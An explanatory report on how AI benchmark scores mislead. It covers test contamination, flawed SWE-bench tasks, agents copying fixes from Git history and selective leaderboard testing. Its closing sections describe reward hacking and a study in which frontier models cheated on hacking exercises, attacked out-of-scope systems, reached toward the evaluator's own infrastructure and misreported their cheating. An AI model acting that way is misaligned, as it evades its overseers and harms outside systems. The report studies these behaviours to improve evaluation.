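Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow" if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related tests. Their evidence that gains are shallow is weaker than their evidence that scores rise. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test for MuSR, so that test could easily have missed a real improvement. The related test for ZebraLogic was a poor match because it consisted of science questions. Only MBPP had a closely matched test, HumanEval, and training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised accuracy there by almost 12 points. The training examples also included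 reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Using a better model to write the reasoning increased the gains, so some of the improvement came from the quality of the explanations.

The team then tested a more realistic rate of duplication, based on their estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples were equivalent to any given MBPP exercise. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with reworded MuSR mysteries, so that each mystery appeared at this rate. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than versions trained without the mysteries. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The rate is realistic for beginner's programming exercises, which are common online, but the team had found no natural equivalents of MuSR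 mysteries.

### The GPQA case

In July 2026, the developers of Soofi S, an open language model for German and English, disclosed that they had trained it on reworded test questions. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the German consortium had wanted paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in both languages, and had collected them in a dataset called AIML-TUDA/QA-base. The developers of Olmo 3 and of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 had used similar material.

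One of the benchmarks was GPQA, whose questions are so hard that experts from other fields get only 34% right after more than half an hour with Google. GPQA has no practice questions, only a single set of test questions, which Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels "train" by default. The Soofi team's software selected data by this label and so included the test. The resulting dataset contained paraphrases of GPQA questions and machine translations of them into German. Some of these questions came from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions according to Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*.

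The whole of QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data prepared for the later training stage in which the team used it. During that stage, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The rise was gradual and looked normal, because scores also rose by 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and by 18.3 points on HumanEval. The team did not train a second model without the leaked questions, so no one can tell how much of the 11-point rise came from them.

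Members of the public found the questions by reading the published dataset shortly after the model's release. The team confirmed this, checked the rest of QA-base, and found that the same mistake had affected three more benchmarks, which it had not used in its evaluation. It removed the GPQA scores from its report, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison, and published a corrected dataset. Its software now selects practice questions from a list based on each benchmark's original publication. The team also plans to search its final training data for runs of words that match its tests, but this would probably have missed these paraphrases and would not have matched the German translations.

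This would have been harder to discover if the team had published only the model. Outsiders could still have run statistical tests on its output, but those give less direct evidence than finding the questions themselves. Spiesberger and colleagues, who likewise could search Olmo 3's data only because its developers had published it, warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. If readers punish developers for faults found only because the data was public, developers have a reason to keep their data secret. Angulo and colleagues suggest that developers state which kinds of contamination they have ruled out, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. None of the model reports and evaluation papers they audited covered all five of their categories.

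Even a small leak of test questions could now change the order of the best models on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists the top three at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place are 0.75 points apart, and one question is worth about half a point. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so high.

### Is it wrong to practise?

One objection is that practising common tasks is a legitimate way to make a useful model. People want programs that flatten nested lists, and a model that has seen many examples will write them better. Some researchers argue that developers should try to cover all common tasks in training instead of relying on a model to cope with unfamiliar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this aim as valid, but say developers who pursue it should make clear that their test questions are not independent of the training data. Angulo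 and colleagues count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

The objection is convincing when the test closely resembles the work. If a company needs a model to write short Python functions, a high MBPP score is useful information even if the model has practised similar exercises, and the improvement on HumanEval suggests that the practice carries over. The objection does not justify training on GPQA's questions, because they serve as a sample of difficult science and hardly anyone needs the answers to those particular questions. Models are also harder to compare fairly when one has practised much more than another, and a score raised by practice is little evidence of how a model handles rare tasks that the practice material does not cover.

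Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related test next to each benchmark. Droste and colleagues' results for Soofi S show why. The model beat the larger Olmo 3 32B by 10.8 points on HumanEval and 7.4 on MBPP, but scored 1.1 points lower on LBPP, a coding test designed with contamination in mind. More practice with exercises like those in the older tests could explain the difference, but so could the kind or difficulty of the problems in LBPP. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

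## What did the most used coding test measure?

For about 18 months from August 2024, developers of coding models mostly used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to report their progress. The test measured whether a model could fix small bugs in well-known Python projects. As scores rose, they depended more on whether a solution matched details the task didn't mention and whether the model had already seen the original solution.

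### From bug report to pass or fail

Researchers built SWE-bench, the larger collection behind it, in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts with an issue, a bug report or request that the project's programmers have already dealt with. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the procedure:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix.
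2. It edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade it.
3. Software runs the tests that belong to the original fix. These fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved.
4. Software also runs tests that passed both before and after the original fix, to check that the model has not broken anything else.
5. The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

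A model needs a scaffold, software that lets it search files and run commands. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, so a score measures the model and the scaffold together.

The hidden tests can reject valid solutions because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. One issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is a report that a setting called "copy" has no effect. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting will be removed, in the exact words that the programmers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

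### How 1,699 tasks became 500

OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove such tasks. Ninety-three developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Each task had three reviewers, who rated its description and its tests from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe). OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer rated its description or tests 2 or higher, or reported another major fault.

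The review removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers marked 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and many tasks had both faults. Of the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take longest to solve and picked the rest at random to reach 500. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original collection and 33.2% of the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

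Most of the remaining tasks were small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a harder test, counted 161 of the tasks that require changing only one or two lines. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the projects' code.

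### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had slowed progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

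They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of the original solution that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the task description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had different faults.

One of the narrow tests concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue, a user had complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, and their test file begins by importing that function by name.

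Suppose a model fixes the problem correctly but calls its function `read_hint`. When Python reaches the import line, it cannot find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before running any tests in that file. The model fails even if its diagrams are perfect, and it can pass only by guessing or remembering the name. This task passed the 2024 review, so none of its three reviewers can have rated the fault as severe.

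A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, shows the opposite fault. The original change fixed three issues with one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's figures imply a rough ceiling for honest scores. This is a calculation from those figures and not a result that OpenAI reported:

flawed tasks = 59.4% of 138 ≈ 82

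share of the whole benchmark = 82 ÷ 500 = 16.4%

ceiling without inside knowledge ≈ 100% − 16.4% = 83.6%

The best score, 80.9%, was therefore within three points of the ceiling. The ceiling is approximate because the engineers judged some of the 82 tasks extremely difficult rather than impossible, so a model could pass a few by guessing well.

The 59.4% is the rate of faults among tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them, and broken tasks are likely to be in that group. Across all of SWE-bench Verified, the known share of faulty tasks is 16.4%, still well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

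Choosing tasks this way also made it harder to find tests that are too lenient, since o3 would have passed many of those. Other evidence suggests that solutions often passed the tests without being acceptable. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that the people who maintain these projects would reject about half of the solutions that passed, after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The study covered agents from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. It did not give them the chance a human programmer would have to revise their work after feedback, so the result does not show that they were incapable of writing acceptable code.

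### Had the models seen the answers?

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score on the 500-task test. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Knowing a project's later history helps on this test but not with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

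OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, and had it try for up to 15 rounds to draw these details out of models from three companies. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Each of the three models reproduced details from certain tasks:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the exact code change when given a short piece of the task description.
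- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number, and reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

GPT-5.2's example is the weakest of the three, because the model was given a hint that a database query should not run when the username is missing, and a good programmer could have worked out most of the two-line fix from that. The other two are hard to explain without exposure during training. But they do not show how much contamination raised scores, and OpenAI did not publish how many tasks showed strong signs of it.

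Comparisons with other code do not settle the question either. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (October 2026) cites a study in which models were much better at naming the relevant file on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks from unrelated projects. The paper cautions that differences between the projects, the length of the issues or the complexity of the fixes could also contribute to such a gap.

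In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or roughly 470 tasks, which is about 10 points above the calculated ceiling. Since the audit left at most 418 tasks without a known fault, the model must have passed about 50 or more of the 82 flawed ones. It could have memorized some of the missing details during training, or guessed them. For example, the name `get_annotation` could be guessed from `get_visibility`, another function in the same module.

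Anthropic checked for memorisation by having a Claude model compare every solution with the original fix. The model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. At Anthropic's reference threshold, the check removed 8% to 15% of the tasks from each of three SWE-bench tests and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview had also improved on private tests, so Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the gain.

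That is good evidence about the 13.1-point gap between the two models on SWE-bench Verified. It is weaker evidence about how Mythos Preview passed the flawed tasks, because remembering one function name might leave few traces for the checker to find. Anthropic also acknowledges that its results are consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions from the original solution.

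### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. In OpenAI's probing, SWE-Bench Pro had shown fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

Deng and colleagues designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid the older test's weaknesses. The original solutions average 107.4 lines of code across 4.1 files. People rewrote the task descriptions, added lists of requirements and, where relevant, specified the function names the tests expect, which should prevent cases like `get_annotation`. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back for later checks, and 276 use private code bought from start-ups.

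The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The team expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, but crawlers can still collect it from the public web. In the team's tests, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. Exposure to the public code might explain part of this gap, but the private tasks may just be harder.

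The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a user of the forum LessWrong posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks done with help from Claude. The most common problem was that tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but its tests still supplied an email address. Another test required the software to return "false", the wrong answer, when checking whether 3 was absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. A commenter who had checked the whole set later reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

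OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise is smaller if measured from the 43.6% that Deng and colleagues found for the best model in their paper. In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

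The audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. These went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents explored each project's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken.

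The reviewers found some tests too strict, others too lenient, and some descriptions misleading or too vague. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a case in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the test | 500 | 731 |
| How OpenAI chose tasks to review | o3 did not solve them consistently | Automated filter |
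| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Judged flawed | About 82 | 200 by agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Flawed share of the whole test | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The figure of about 30% should therefore be compared with 16.4%, not 59.4%. It could still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

A similar calculation suggests that the best model had already scored higher than is possible without inside knowledge. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Those tasks are too easy to pass, but another 24.7% have faults that could make a correct solution fail. If none of that 24.7% could be solved without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 75%, and the best model scored 80.3%. Some of those tasks were probably solvable anyway, but there was also an easier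 way to get inside knowledge.

### Solutions left in the history

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* distinguishes between answers that were available during training, answers that a model can reach during the test, and answers that the testing software reveals. SWE-Bench Pro had the second problem. Programmers use a tool called Git to record every change to a project. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the test environments included this full record, which contained the original solution, so an agent could look up the solution without having memorised it. The company Datacurve discovered this while promoting its own coding test, DeepSWE, so it had a commercial interest in the finding.

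Other evaluators confirmed the weakness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the project's history from the agent and blocking access to GitHub, and warns that the official test environments may remain unprotected. Epoch AI deletes later history and blocks the internet when it runs SWE-bench Verified. Scores obtained with and without such precautions are not directly comparable.

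Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the history. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. Copying by other agents may have caused some of this change, but DeepSWE also contains different tasks.

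### An auditor with a stake in the result

OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits when the industry uses tests on which its models do well. In *Good leaderboards gamed*, Reiter (2025) had already accused large developers of adjusting benchmarks and leaderboard rules to favour their own systems, and gave SWE-bench as an example. The Codex result gave OpenAI a reason to welcome the end of SWE-Bench Pro. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the withdrawal came in the same week that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The audit of SWE-bench Verified also selected tasks based only on the failures of an OpenAI model, although it could have used models from several companies.

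However, the faults are real. The first audit discredited a benchmark that OpenAI had helped create. Outsiders found similar faults in SWE-Bench Pro months before OpenAI did, and Artificial Analysis stopped using it before OpenAI did. Anyone can check examples such as `get_annotation` against the public code, though the percentages are harder to verify.

OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either 2026 audit, although it had released all its reviewers' ratings in 2024. As a result, other researchers cannot dispute individual decisions, recalculate scores without the flawed tasks, or tell which of the 82 flawed tasks Claude Mythos Preview passed.

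### Should every leaderboard carry an audit trail?

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would state how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, how it was checked for leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

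Such a trail would have helped a company choosing a coding tool in 2025 to see, alongside "70% on SWE-bench Verified", how many tasks depended on hidden names and how the model scored without them. Developers can already produce part of this, as Anthropic's scores at different levels of memorisation screening show. The trail could also discourage readers from treating small differences as meaningful. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench Verified and could not determine which entry was better in any pair.

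Cost is becoming less of an objection to auditing benchmarks because AI agents can do much of the checking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes audits of eight benchmarks. On nearly all of them, the auditing software found more major faults when it could read records of models' attempts as well as the tasks. Removing every task flagged this way raised scores by 10.5% on average and changed the rankings.

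The proposal has limits. A published list of hidden function names would end up in web crawls and help later models pass the flawed tests. Benchmark makers could reduce this risk by naming the faulty tasks without giving the missing details. Disclosure may also change little if developers keep using the same headline number. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their 2026 scores and kept reporting the scores.

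Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal tests, where it is harder to enforce. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose what the test contains or how anyone checked it. An audit trail written by the company would be better than nothing, but outsiders could not verify it without access to the tasks. For public benchmarks, the proposal is worthwhile if it includes verdicts on individual tasks, because other people can then check the auditor's work.

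### What came next

OpenAI asked for new tests written by experienced developers instead of tests assembled from old GitHub changes, but it did not recommend a specific replacement for SWE-Bench Pro. Some model developers still use SWE-Bench Pro with precautions. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model report from August, includes a score from a modified version that keeps agents from finding the answers in the project's history.

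Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with Cognition's FrontierCode in October 2026 and moved to a newer version of FrontierCode in November. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, that version has 132 unpublished tasks and grades whether a maintainer would accept the change, which addresses the problem METR found. A solution scores zero if it fails an essential check, and otherwise between 70% and 100%. Agents can use the internet, but they score zero if a program or an AI judge finds that they looked up the original solution.

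Keeping the tasks private makes leaks less likely, but outsiders also cannot check them for faults like the one in the pyreverse task. Cognition sells a coding agent too, so the conflict of interest remains. Private tests can also be very small. The best agent solved 38.8% of Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses code licensed from companies, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, so each is worth 10 percentage points.

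Longer tasks have made coding tests difficult again. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduced 20 tasks on which agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt, and the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of them in June. Its developers had reviewed the tests for loopholes, but agents still tried to exploit the environment or the grading software in 13.8% of attempts.

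## What does competition for high scores do to models?

Developers compete on benchmark scores because customers, investors and journalists use them to compare models. Competition affects which scores developers publish, which can make a model look better without changing it. It also affects training, where a model may learn whatever raises the score. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in the 1970s when writing about monetary policy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less useful once people target it.

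### Picking the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores, using a formula for how likely one model is to beat another:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)]

A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it contains random error. A developer who enters several variants of a model and publishes only the best result benefits from that error.

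Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many variants privately. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private variants on the Arena's main leaderboard and Meta had 27, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The researchers did not have these variants' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained from testing them.

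An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and the standard error of each score, the typical size of its random error, is 10 points. The best score will on average be too high by

excess = standard error × m(N)

where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | m(N) | Average excess with a standard error of 10 |
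|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten variants. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

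LMArena disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies' scores overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who can keep the 1069 and discard the 1052 benefits from that noise.

The operators had a better case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation: a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that gain corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points.

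### How much of the gain is luck?

LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is what a good benchmark should do. This is partly true, because real variants are not equally good. If their true scores have a standard deviation of D, the expected lead of the best-scoring variant over the average has two parts:

real improvement = m(N) × D² ÷ √(D² + SE²)

luck = m(N) × SE² ÷ √(D² + SE²)

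Here SE is the standard error. If D and SE are both 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will, on average, score about 28 points above the mean, with 14 points from real improvement and 14 from luck.

New votes reduce the part of the winner's score that came from luck. If a developer picks the winner after 2,000 votes and the Arena then collects another 2,000, the 14 points that came from luck shrink to about 7. After 6,000 new votes, about 3.5 remain. If the Arena discarded the votes that the developer had used to choose, these points would, on average, disappear immediately.

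LMArena planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. In this example, half of the luck would still be in the score when the label was removed. LMArena also planned to state that every developer may test several variants. The main change that Singh and colleagues wanted was for every score to be published permanently, including those of variants that developers never release, but LMArena's plans did not include this.

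The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Several of these researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison criticised an earlier reply in which LMArena said it published only the score of the model a developer released. A developer can still see all the private scores before deciding which model to release.

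### Llama 4 and undisclosed test set-ups

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the Arena leaderboard when Meta launched it in April 2025. The ranked version was experimental and tuned for conversation, and the public could not download it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model optimised for human preference. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

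Surge AI, which sells human feedback on AI models, says the leaderboard version answered a question about the time with a long list of options, bold text and emojis. It also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has an interest in criticising unpaid voters, and its reviewers' judgements are not necessarily better. But the difference between second and 32nd place is much larger than luck would usually produce among equal variants, which suggests that Meta had changed the model's behaviour to suit the voters.

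A developer can also raise a score by changing the test set-up, such as the number of tries, the amount of reasoning or the tools available. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models gives an example on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. When the models' results drew on 32 reasoned answers to each question, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.3%. In the more usual set-up, with five worked examples and no extended reasoning, GPT-4 led 86.4% to 83.7%.

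Google published both comparisons, so a careful reader could see that the ranking depended on the set-up. If a developer publishes only a score, readers cannot tell whether a competitor would have done as well under the same conditions. Trying many set-ups and reporting the best result also lets luck raise the score, as trying many variants does.

### Why rankings can be sound when scores are not

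Researchers tested ImageNet models on the same 50,000 pictures for years, and published mainly the methods that did well on them. Statistical theory gives reason to worry about this. If n is the number of pictures and k is the number of models, and researchers choose the models without looking at earlier results, luck should raise the best score on average by no more than

√(ln k ÷ 2n)

If researchers test 1,000 models on the same 50,000 pictures without using earlier results to design new models, the best score can exceed that model's true accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. But researchers do look at earlier results and build on the methods that worked. In the worst case, the excess can then be of the order of √(k ÷ n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of pictures, or about 14 points.

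*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) checked whether this had happened. It tested existing models on ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original test that Recht and colleagues made with new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, close to the worst case.

The rankings, however, largely held, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to quirks of the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of selection. The new photographs were probably a little harder. Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that most of the drop came from a statistical bias in how the replication selected its pictures, leaving only about 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained.

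The computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks, which he calls "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He argues that a score depends on many incidental features of a test, such as how its makers chose the pictures and how many labels are wrong. These features affect all the models in roughly similar ways, so they matter less when comparing models. A benchmark can therefore identify the better of two models even if it is a poor guide to how often either will be right in use.

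This case is strongest when everyone trains on the same data, as most competitors on ImageNet did. Developers of language models choose their own training data and seldom publish it, so one model may have had much more training on the test's tasks than another. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that newer models scored better than older ones trained with similar computing power, but that the advantage largely disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task-relevant data.

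Hardt and colleagues therefore suggest giving every model the same fine-tuning before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but outsiders often can't fine-tune commercial models. It also measures how good a model can become, while most users want to know how good it already is. Even a sound ranking by average accuracy is a poor guide to how models perform on rare cases. For example, CLIP and an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy had very different results on sketches.

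### Training on the leaderboard's own questions

Private testing on the Arena gives developers data as well as scores. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can keep every request users send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

To measure how much this data helps, the team fine-tuned a model on three mixtures of equal size, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from the Arena. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests whose results correlate closely with the Arena's. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when trained with 70%. It improved little on other kinds of tasks.

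The experiment shows that a developer with Arena data could teach a model to do well on Arena-style requests without making it much better at other things. It does not establish that OpenAI or Google trained on their Arena data. LMArena objected that the experiment did not show that the model would gain as much from human voters, because an AI judge scores ArenaHard. This is a fair caution about the size of the effect.

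### How an automatic grader rewards shortcuts

After initial training on web data, developers train chatbots and coding models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is usually automatic because people cannot score millions of attempts. For coding tasks, it often runs tests on the program the model wrote.

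Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. For example, a model whose program fails a difficult test can fix the program or mark the test to be skipped. If the grader only checks that no test failed, both approaches get full marks.

A simplified model shows how such a habit can spread. Let x be the probability that the model tries a shortcut, h the chance that the shortcut earns the reward, and s the chance that an honest attempt does. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each round of training changes the model's tendency to take the shortcut in proportion to

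x × (1 − x) × (h − s)

The pressure toward a shortcut is positive whenever the shortcut succeeds more often than honest effort, whatever the developer intended. If the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time and honest attempts 30%, the pressure is 0.0006 when the model tries the shortcut once in 1,000 attempts and 0.15 when it does so half the time. A shortcut can therefore remain rare for much of training and then spread quickly. The pressure is greatest on tasks that the model cannot solve honestly, because honest attempts then always fail.

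Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, presents evidence that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck and that successful cheating during training reinforces the habit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares 13 models more directly, on multi-step tasks where they could skip a required check, infer the answer from nearby information or tamper with the grading functions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9% of cases, the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, a close relative with less of this training, cheated much less.

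However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0%, even though Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. The method does not make reward hacking inevitable, and much depends on the tasks, the grader and the rest of the training.

### How often do models cheat?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI tested five models on hacking exercises, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Each exercise has rules about which systems the model may attack. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone.

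All five models attempted to cheat. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each had 475 runs, with these results:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates, but it could easily explain the gaps between models with adjacent rates. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating. Common methods of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the exercise and probing the testing software for the answer.

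A configuration error made one exercise impossible. A model kept trying to cheat on it and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. That same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while cheating on a cybersecurity test, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

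The AISI rates are probably too low, because an AI monitor looked for cheating and may have missed some of it. The models' own accounts were also unreliable. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and when AISI asked them afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The study covered only hacking exercises, which call for breaking into things, so its rates may not apply to office work or ordinary programming.

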